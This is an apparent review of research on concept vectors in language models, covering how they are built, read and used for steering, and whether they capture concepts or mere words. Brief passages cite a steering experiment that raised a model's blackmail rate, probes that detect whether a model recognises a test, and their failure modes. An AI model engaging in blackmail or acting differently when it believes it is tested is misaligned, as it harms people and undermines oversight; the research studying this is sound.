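# Do concept vectors in language models track a concept or the words that name it?

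## How concept vectors are made, and how a word can stand in for a concept

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and predicts the next word from them. Researchers often look for a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as anger, honesty or a ring in mathematics. They call this direction a *concept vector*. They use it to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model processes a text, and can also use it to push the model's writing towards the concept.

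The results of much of this work are ambiguous. Suppose a classifier that uses only the model's internal numbers separates the sentence "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral one. It may have detected anger or the word "furious", and Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that the result fits both readings equally well. Several widely used collections of emotional text name the emotion outright, so more data of the same sort cannot show which reading is right. Keeman's solution is a set of short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it.

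### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Here, an *activation* is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

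Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model scores every earlier token by relevance, then adds a weighted sum of their information to the token's vector, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a primer for researchers, describes the result as a progressive refinement of what each token means in its context. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next word.

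An activation can therefore carry traces of the word at its own position, the words before it and the word the model is about to write. The mixture changes from early layers to late ones. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message about a marriage. Things had been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, and both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, the readings for happiness differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, they still differed during the party sentence, even though its words were identical. A vector from an early layer is more likely to follow individual words, but the layer alone doesn't show whether a particular vector does.

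### The recipe

The method began as a contrast between two words and took shape within a few months of 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on the prompt "Love", then added the difference back while the model continued some other text (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). They named the technique activation addition. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treated reading and controlling concepts as parts of one approach and tried both on honesty, emotion and power-seeking. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs.

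Researchers today start making a concept vector by choosing *source contexts*, the texts that the model processes while they record its activations. Some of these texts must evoke the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". They began half of the prompts with a *prefix*, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 stories in which a character experiences the emotion. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) builds the vector for a simple concept from a single noun, such as "Trumpets", contrasted with 50 other nouns, so its data don't separate the concept of a trumpet from the word.

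The negative contexts matter as much as the positive ones. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrast with the opposite from contrast with absence. The same texts with positive sentiment can yield one vector when contrasted with negative texts and another when contrasted with texts that have no sentiment at all. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all their emotions. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) pair each concept with its antagonist, for example genuine pursuit of a goal with "reward hacking", where an agent collects the reward without doing the job. For each of 1,036 such pairs, a language model writes a shared setup and then two stories from it. The aim is a *matched pair*, two texts alike in wording, length and setting that differ in the concept under test.

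Next the researcher picks a layer, often in the middle of the model or somewhat later, and a *reading position*, the token or tokens at which to record. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) builds vectors for mathematical concepts by reading the last token of each text. Sofroniew and colleagues average over a story from its 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and Panickssery and colleagues read the letter "A" or "B" that answers a multiple-choice question. The reading position can greatly affect the results. When Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only which of four closing tokens they read, the share of fears they could steer the model towards ranged from about 9% to about 75%.

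What remains is to average and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the positive contexts and μ₋ the mean over the negative ones. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering methods, reports that this difference of means is the form researchers use most often. Other researchers, including Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), fit a predictor to labelled activations and take the concept vector from it. Subtracting the means cancels whatever the two sets of contexts have in common and leaves whatever differs between them on average, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

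To measure the concept in a new text, one takes an activation h and computes a *readout*, either as a projection or as a cosine:

projection: s(h) = (h · v) / ‖v‖

cosine: c(h) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The projection grows with the size of the activation; the cosine depends only on the angle between activation and vector, and lies between −1 and 1. *Steering* uses the same vector in the other direction. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

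h + αv

where the number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Many researchers scale the added vector to the typical length of activations at that layer, so that a given strength means roughly the same thing in different models. If α is too large, the text degrades into nonsense.

An example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. If the positive texts average (3, 1) and the negative texts (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). A new activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4 onto v and, since its length is 5, a cosine of 0.8. Steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (5, 3). The calculation is the same whether the first number stands for anger or for the presence of the word "furious".

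### Tools for testing a vector

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. High accuracy shows only that the activations contain something that correlates with the label in the dataset used.

For scores rather than yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A vector can have a good AUROC even if its direction is unstable. With only eight stories on each side, Scherbakov and colleagues obtained vectors that separated unseen stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, yet two vectors built independently had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.99. A direction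 this stable is not due to chance, but it could still come from a word that recurs throughout the positive stories. Researchers therefore also use a *text-only baseline*, which makes the same measurement from word counts or some other description of the text, without the model's activations.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and then work out what each one responds to.

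A language-model *judge* is a second model that grades text. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, how much an answer displayed the behaviour they were steering towards. A judge is more flexible than a word count, which Turner and colleagues used for one of their tests. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions steered towards weddings contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. Counting words is a reasonable measure for a topic such as weddings, but for anger it would assume that using anger words is the same as expressing anger, which is the point in question. A judge may make the same mistake when an answer contains the word "furious".

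### What a vector may track in place of the concept

A *word cue* is a word that reveals the concept, whether it appears in the input or the model is about to write it. A vector relies on a *lexical shortcut* if its readout or steering effect depends on word cues but researchers attribute that effect to the concept.

The simplest possibility is that the vector tracks a word in the input. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a clear case in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, where a sparse-autoencoder feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary". When they amplified the feature moderately, the model did not write about anything primary. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

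A vector may also track a word that the model is about to write. In a later layer of Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found a feature that promotes the word "hair", although none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are forms of that word. When the feature was amplified, the model continued a neutral opening with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Emotion vectors also promote related words. Sofroniew and colleagues passed their vectors directly through the matrix that converts activations into next-word scores, a technique known as the logit lens, and the vector for "angry" raised the scores of "anger", "rage" and "fury". They rightly take this as a sign that the vector belongs to the right emotion, but a vector that represented only the angry words the model was about to write would pass the same check. Gangloff calls the concept vector itself, which is used to detect the concept,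 the *reading vector*, and calls the direction that most raises the chance of writing the concept's name the *writing vector*, and whether the two coincide has to be measured.

Source contexts can also differ in format or topic, without any telltale word. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real request. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model rewrite ordinary user requests in the style of benchmark questions, such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the items from a conversational test set. After training on data in which tests and real requests each appeared in both formats, the error on rewritten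 requests fell to 7.2%. This is encouraging, but the new probe's test items came from the same four sources as its training items, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Topic can mislead similarly. If most of the angry stories in a collection are about stolen money, a vector for money trouble will look like a vector for anger.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and a vector can still track the concept as well. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer letter always cluster by whether the letter is "A" or "B". From about a third of the way through the layers, they also cluster by the behaviour the answer expresses. A vector made from these activations can therefore carry some information about both the letter and the behaviour.

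### Why the answer matters

This ambiguity affects what a successful experiment shows. "The model represents anger at this layer" is a much stronger claim than "the model represents, at this layer, words that name anger", and Keeman notes that the weaker claim is enough to explain the usual results on texts that contain such words. Sofroniew and colleagues removed from their vectors the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, but still think it likely that the vectors reflect some quirks of the story collection.

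Steering experiments have the same problem. In one scenario that Gangloff cites from the work on Claude, steering with an emotion vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. This is a causal effect on behaviour that a developer would want to know about whatever the vector contains, but the explanation depends on what it contains. If the vector stands for an emotion, the result is evidence about how the model responds to emotional situations. If it mostly shifts vocabulary, the model may be continuing the kind of story in which such words occur.

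A monitor that detects desperation by relying on desperate words would raise false alarms on a novel that uses them, and could miss a model that wrote calm, technical prose during a hopeless task. Devbunova similarly warns that regulators or developers who rely on probe accuracy to test evaluation awareness could systematically overestimate how well a model distinguishes a test from real use, when the probe detects only the layout of an exam.

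## Theory: what a difference of averages can and cannot identify

It is possible to work out in advance what a difference of means contains. Suppose that every property of a text has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the text has the property. Researchers call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis*:

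h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the direction for the first property, with length 1, and c₁ is the strength of that property in the text. Averaging over each set of texts and subtracting gives

v = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + … + Δₙaₙ

where Δ₁ is the average strength of the first property in the positive texts minus its average strength in the negative ones. A property disappears from the vector only if the two averages are equal.

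### A worked example

Suppose that anger, anger words and the format of an instruction have perpendicular directions. The positive texts average (1, 0.8, 0.5) on these properties, because most of them name the emotion and many begin with an instruction to act furious. The negative texts average zero on all three, so the vector is (1, 0.8, 0.5). Dividing it by its length, about 1.37, gives (0.73, 0.58, 0.36). These are the scores of texts that have only anger, only anger words or only the instruction format, each at strength 1. The table compares this vector with the ones that better-matched texts would give.

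| Text to score | Words and format both differ | Only format matched | Words and format matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, no anger words | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Anger words, no anger | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Anger words in an instruction, no anger | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0 |

With the first vector, a threshold of 0.5 accepts both the angry text and the text that merely contains anger words. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a calm instruction with anger words scores higher than an angry story without them. Matching the format alone changes little. The vector becomes (1, 0, 0), which gives 1 for anger and 0 for the words, only when the word and format differences are both zero. A researcher can make the word difference zero by removing the anger words from the positive texts or by adding equally many to the negative ones, in phrases like "a furious pace".

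Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted an unwanted difference of this kind in a real model's data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and built two data sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single cluster of topics. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so that direction accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. The skewed vector's steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the natural mix. Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector raised its score to 0.583.

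That repair needed topic labels, which researchers seldom have. Xenos and colleagues' own method doesn't need them. It keeps the directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. The method works well for a topic that also appears in the other classes. If anger words occur only in the angry texts, though, the method cannot distinguish them from the target, so it does not remove them.

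The unwanted difference can also lie in the model's answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that accepted every inference it was given. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice. To correct this, they computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. On questions of the second kind, succeeding is almost the same as answering "contradiction", so the vector contained the label. Adding it only on the types of question that the model had got wrong raised accuracy to 100%. Adding it on types that the model already handled lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model then answered "contradiction" there too. Yuan and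 Vlachos suggest balancing the labels among successes and failures, which amounts to setting one Δ to zero.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) separated the directions summed in a steering vector. They paired each positive activation with a similar negative one and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A vector made by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones contained directions for refusing a request, presumably because models tend to refuse unsafe requests. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

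### Overlapping directions

Two concept vectors are *entangled axes* if we cannot read or move one independently of the other. In the example above, the directions were perpendicular, and the problem came entirely from the choice of texts. If the directions overlap, a problem remains even with a perfect choice of texts.

Let a be the direction for anger and w the direction for anger words, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Suppose that a researcher has found a exactly. A text that contains only the word has the activation w, and its score is a · w = 0.6. The usual remedy is to project the word direction out of the anger vector:

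a′ = a − (a · w)w

The new vector is perpendicular to w, so the word alone now scores 0. It is also less sensitive to anger. The length of a′ is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, and after rescaling to length 1 the vector gives 0.8 for anger, compared with 1 for a.

This works if the researcher knows w. In practice, the word direction is estimated with another difference of means, which has the same weaknesses. In the example with three perpendicular axes, if the texts with the words are also somewhat angrier than the texts without them, the estimate might be (0.5, 1, 0). Projecting this out of (1, 0.8, 0.5) leaves (0.48, −0.24, 0.5). Format now has the largest weight, and anger words lower the score. When this direction is scaled to unit length, an angry text scores 0.65 without the words and 0.33 with them.

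A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, and a model presumably represents more properties than that, so some of their directions must overlap. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, prove that the same difference vector then fits many different mixtures of concepts. For example, in two dimensions, let anger be (1, 0), urgency (0, 1) and anger words (0.6, 0.8). The difference vector (0.6, 0.8) could come from texts that differ only in their anger words, or from texts that differ by 0.6 in anger and 0.8 in urgency. Even someone who knew all three directions exactly could not tell which from the vector alone.

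Gao and colleagues conclude that a text's difference vector cannot reliably predict how the text will respond to steering. They compared pairs of texts on a small Gemma model and found practically no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of the two difference vectors and the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. The theory predicts this, but noisy judgements of when a concept first appears could produce the same result. The proofs also concern an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one output, and the model's hidden activations only approximate that space.

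### Overlap and co-occurrence

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate the overlap of two directions from how often their concepts occur together. They study the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, and define the interference between features i and j as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the dot product of the two directions, π is how often both features are active at once, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. With ρ = 0.6 and M = 1, two features that are active together in 1% of cases have an interference of 0.006. If they are active together in half of all cases, it is 0.3.

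Overlap and interference can move in opposite directions. When Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, the overlap across all pairs of features grew during training, while interference fell from its peak. Training had mainly separated directions that were active together. A researcher who looks only at the cosines between concept vectors would miss such a drop in interference.

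Features that occur together and features whose directions overlap cause separate problems for a concept vector. When anger and anger words occur together in the texts, a difference of means will contain both, even if their directions are perpendicular and their interference is therefore zero. Two features that are never active together also have zero interference, but a vector for one still gives a false score of 0.6 on a text that has only the other. Costa and Tolooshams designed the interference measure to describe how features combine when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation, not to measure false alarms, and they do not claim that it predicts behaviour.

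Co-occurrence matters most when two concepts always occur together. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove that one can recover the directions of single concepts from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts at once. One of their pairs, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", differs in appeal, colour and texture but not in shape. Their method accounts for all the differences with as few concept changes per pair as possible.

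The proof assumes that activations are linear in the concepts and that the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions. Concepts that stay fixed within every pair cancel, so only the ones that vary need to fit in the space, which avoids the ambiguity that Gao and colleagues describe. The pairs must also be diverse enough that, for any two varying concepts, each changes in some pair where the other stays fixed. If anger and anger words always change together, this condition fails, and the proof gives no way to separate them.

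Researchers therefore don't need perfectly matched pairs, as long as some of their texts express anger without using the words for it and others use those words without expressing anger. But the method doesn't label the directions it recovers, so someone still has to work out which one represents anger and which represents vocabulary.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Researchers often support a concept vector by showing that it steers the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering results alone cannot single out one vector. Their proof uses a linear approximation: adding αv to an activation changes the model's next-word scores by αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the activation on the score of each word. Its *null space* consists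 of the directions n for which Jn = 0, so moving along them leaves every score unchanged. For any such n,

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and the vectors v and v + n have the same effect. Since n can have any length, there are infinitely many such vectors.

The stated assumptions are mild. The network must be smooth enough for the approximation, the prompts must be varied enough to bring out the concept, and at least some directions must affect the output. But the argument also needs J's null space to contain a nonzero vector, and it may not, because a vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions. Each prompt also has its own Jacobian, so v and v + n are equivalent on all prompts only if n lies in the null space of every one.

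Where the result holds, it also matters for readouts. If only the first of two numbers affects the output, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically. But when each vector is scaled to unit length and used as a readout on the activation (0, 1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.98. If the second number represents the format of the prompt, the readout from (1, 5) mostly measures format, even though the vector steers as well as (1, 0).

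Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof. Using 200 prompts, they found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 directions, and they treated the rest as inert. They acknowledge that they have not shown these inert directions to be the null space of J. With one activation per prompt, their data could span at most 200 dimensions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a strong effect.

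They also added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Classifiers found almost no change in the traits, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models, but the next-word scores did change. For formality in Llama, a perpendicular direction as long as the original vector moved the scores by 64 units, compared with 119 for the vector itself. For truthfulness in Qwen, the perpendicular direction moved them by 118 units and the vector by 113. These directions were clearly outside the null space, and they changed the output in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect.

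Still, very different vectors can pass the same behavioural test. Venkatesh and Kurapath built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine with the difference of means ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the traits measured under the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This comparison does not rule out that both vectors did little, which would also give similar results. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven types of prompt on 36 data sets on behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, they gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A good steering result is therefore weak evidence that a particular direction is the one the model uses for the concept.

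### States that no prompt produces

Steering may also produce an activation that no prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this is almost surely the case, if the match must be exact. Only a finite number of prompts fit into a model's context window, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points and is very unlikely to land exactly on another.

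The proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth components, this function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. They assume that the weights start from a continuous random distribution and go through a finite number of ordinary training steps.

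One version of the theorem covers difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two texts on each side. The claim could fail with only one text on each side, because adding the difference between two activations to one of them gives exactly the other. Another version covers vectors chosen to force a match at one token, in which case the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorem shows little about how unusual a steered state is, because it holds for a vector of any length, including one too short to change any word of the output. It does not cover near matches, which might lead to the same behaviour, or the rounding of numbers in real hardware, which can make different activations identical.

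The experiments give more information about the distance between steered activations and those that prompts produce. In three small models, a search procedure recovered prompts from their ordinary activations, token by token. On steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. The closest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The search considered only prompts as long as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried putting up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With many examples, the model adopted the behaviour, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

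Steering can put a model in a state that text does not produce, and the model may use a concept vector's direction differently there than in ordinary processing. This makes steering weaker evidence of what the vector represents. Readouts on ordinary text don't have this problem, because they don't change the activations.

### Context as evidence, steering as prior belief

Examples in a prompt and steering can nevertheless have similar effects on what a model writes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain both as changes in the model's belief about a concept, for example that it is playing a certain character. In Bayesian terms, the log odds of a belief are the log odds before any evidence plus a term for the evidence. Examples in the prompt supply the evidence, and steering changes the starting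 point:

log odds = aα + b + γNᵖ

α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and p is less than 1 because each additional example adds less than the last. The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a probe's log odds for a concept rise in proportion to the activation's component along the concept's direction, adding αv raises them by the same amount regardless of the text.

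Because the terms add up, steering can replace examples. With the illustrative values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and p = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering, 16 at α = 1, and 4 at α = 2. Probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, so behaviour can change abruptly near even odds.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, such as one that believes life has no meaning. After seeing up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the constants on some steering strengths and used them to predict the results for others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results. Half of the persona's answers were "yes" and half "no", so a vector that only favoured one of these words could not have produced the overall effect.

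The fit is impressive, but it covers only average behaviour at moderate strengths, for vectors made in one way and concepts that are either present or absent. The derivation also assumes that concept directions are nearly perpendicular, and Gao and colleagues' argument casts doubt on that assumption in general. The shape of the curve also does not show what a vector contains. If a vector simply raised the score of the word "furious" by a fixed amount per unit of strength, the log odds of that word would also follow a straight line and its probability an S-shaped curve.

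Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent inside the model if no prompt reproduces a steered activation. The two positions are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts how likely an answer is, and different internal states can make the same answer equally likely.

### How steering can imitate a prompt token

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head outputs a weighted average. Adding a token to the prompt adds one item to that average. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that changing the state of a token already in the prompt can give exactly the same head output as adding a new one.

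Suppose the existing token has a weight of 1 and the new token would have a weight of 3. The existing token can have the same effect as both if its weight rises to 4 and its information becomes a blend of one quarter its original information and three quarters the new token's. This requires changing the weight and the information independently. The theorem therefore assumes that some change to the token's state alters how much attention it receives without altering the information it passes on.

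The change that achieves this depends on the context, the prompt token and the position from which the head attends. The same change also works for some other positions, and the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the set of states for which the match is exact. Longer prompts add constraints, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. The proof covers a single layer with all other states held fixed. Zhu and Zhu point out that it doesn't establish that a steered model and a prompted model behave alike when they generate text freely. The proof is consistent with the theorem on unreachable states, because two different sets of activations can produce the same weighted average.

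Zhu and Zhu report that the changes they construct correlate highly with difference-of-means vectors. It is therefore plausible that such a vector often does roughly what a well-chosen prompt token would do. If that token is "furious", it may pass on the identity of the word as well as the anger, and a vector that imitates the token would then carry both.

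## Experiments on the choice of prefix, context and reading position

In theory, a difference of means contains every property on which the positive and negative texts differ on average. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering a model from one word to another, lists the usual differences: length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. Several groups have measured the effect of the source context or the reading position by changing it and keeping the rest of the method fixed. Most methods use one of four kinds of context.

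| Source context | Example | Reading position | What the researcher subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role or instruction prefix | "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", then a question | A token at the end of the prompt | Similar questions without the prefix |
| One-word request | "Tell me about bread" | The last token before the reply | The average over other words |
| Story | A paragraph in which a character is desperate | Every token from about the 50th | Stories about other emotions, or about the opposite |
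| Open sentence | "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" | The last token | Sentences that lead to something else |

A prefix and a one-word request include the concept's name. An open sentence stops just before the name, and a story may or may not include it.

### One-word requests

Studies of concept injection often use the one-word recipe. Researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prompted Claude models with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation recorded the same way for other words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

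Every prompt contains the same request, so subtracting the average over other words cancels it. This leaves what is specific to the word, including its meaning, its spelling and the reply the model is about to give. A reply to "Tell me about bread" will very probably contain "bread", so the vector could represent the word both as something the model has just read and as something it is about to write.

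Later studies vary the method. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the request and the reading position and applies them to thousands of words. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the phrase "Here is a word:" followed by the word, averages over the word's tokens, and subtracts the average over 99 baseline words. The model's upcoming reply probably affects this vector less, but the phrase presents the word as a word, so its spelling may affect the vector more. Both studies call the result a concept vector, although neither method separates the concept from the word.

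These studies mostly don't need that separation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which applies Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts, similarly notes that a model given a "bread" vector near its final layers can be expected to write "bread". Detecting that something is unusual is harder, but a model could detect an injected word as easily as an injected concept, so a correct report is not evidence that the vector represents more than the word.

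Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) show in *Steering Awareness* that such results can depend closely on the recipe. They trained seven models to report injected concepts, using one-word vectors with 152 baseline words. They also built vectors in other ways and rescaled them to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of injections with the original recipe and 91% with vectors from logistic regression, which had a cosine of 0.86 with the originals. With the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, the cosine was 0.29 and the detection rate 1%. The model had learned to recognise directions like those the original recipe produces, but the principal component may simply be a poor vector for the concept, leaving little to recognise.

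Lindsey made one vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for text in capital letters. When Lindsey injected it into Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. The two texts differed in typography, but the model described the difference as a meaning. Capitals often stand for shouting, so a vector that tracks format can also be related to a concept.

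### Role prefixes and the token to read

A prefix can evoke concepts that are hard to put in one word. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 512 concepts, with roughly 100 in each of five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas such as Aristotle, experts in a field, and moods. They put the prefix at the start of the prompt and read the activations at the end, where Llama's chat format always inserts the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Since these tokens are the same in every prompt, any information about marriage in their activations must have reached them through attention.

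The table gives the share of successful steering on Llama 3.1 8B for each reading position.

| Reading position | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
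| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Vectors read at the closing marker steer the model almost perfectly for moods and hardly at all for fears, whereas at the opening marker fears do slightly better than moods. These vectors come from the kind of predictor that Beaglehole and colleagues introduced for the purpose, but a plain difference of means is just as sensitive to the reading position. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded on 72.5% of fears at the opening marker and 5.9% at the closing one, and on 9.2% and 43.1% of experts, respectively.

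With four tokens and 32 layers there are 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose a token for each layer by how much attention it pays to the prefix:

t* = argmaxₜ maxₚ Σⱼ Aₚ(t, j)

Here Aₚ(t, j) is the attention weight from token t to the j-th token of the prefix in prompt p. For each candidate token, they sum the weights over the whole prefix and take the highest total across prompts, then keep the token with the largest result. This raised average success to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the closing marker that earlier work used. The best single token reached 61.3%, so choosing a separate token for each layer accounts for only part of the gain.

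They also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix, but this worked less well. They suspect that some of the change is unrelated to the concept, because adding a prefix also shifts the position of every later token.

Davarmanesh and colleagues next change the labels. A prefix about being afraid of snakes should matter a great deal for the question "What is your greatest fear?" and very little for "What color is the sky?", but the usual method labels both prompts 1. They instead use a *soft label*, the total attention from the chosen token to the prefix, which might be 0.6 for the question about fear and 0.1 for the one about the sky. Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0. With soft labels, average success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.2% to 94.8%.

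They tried more steering strengths with the soft labels than with the ordinary labels, but giving the ordinary labels the same range made little difference. The full method also ranks layers by attention to the prefix, but this doesn't explain the 94.8%, which they obtained by steering every layer except the first. On Llama 3.1 70B, soft labels lowered success from 83.0% to 72.5% with the original amount of data. With three times as much data, they did about as well as ordinary labels. All these figures are somewhat high because GPT-4o graded the answers to five questions, and only the best answer to each question across steering strengths counted.

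It is less clear what the better vectors contain. A token that attends to the prefix collects information from it, and the prefix includes the word "marriage" as well as the fear. Some steered answers go beyond the concept's name. A model steered towards being overjoyed wrote in capitals that it wanted to fly to Bora Bora, and one steered towards a fear of bacteria described tapeworms in contaminated water as "a microscopic horror". A model steered towards a fear of mushrooms wrote that its fear would take the form of a mushroom. That answer fits the concept, but a fear of mushrooms is difficult to express without mentioning them, so for such concepts the score can't distinguish the fear from the word.

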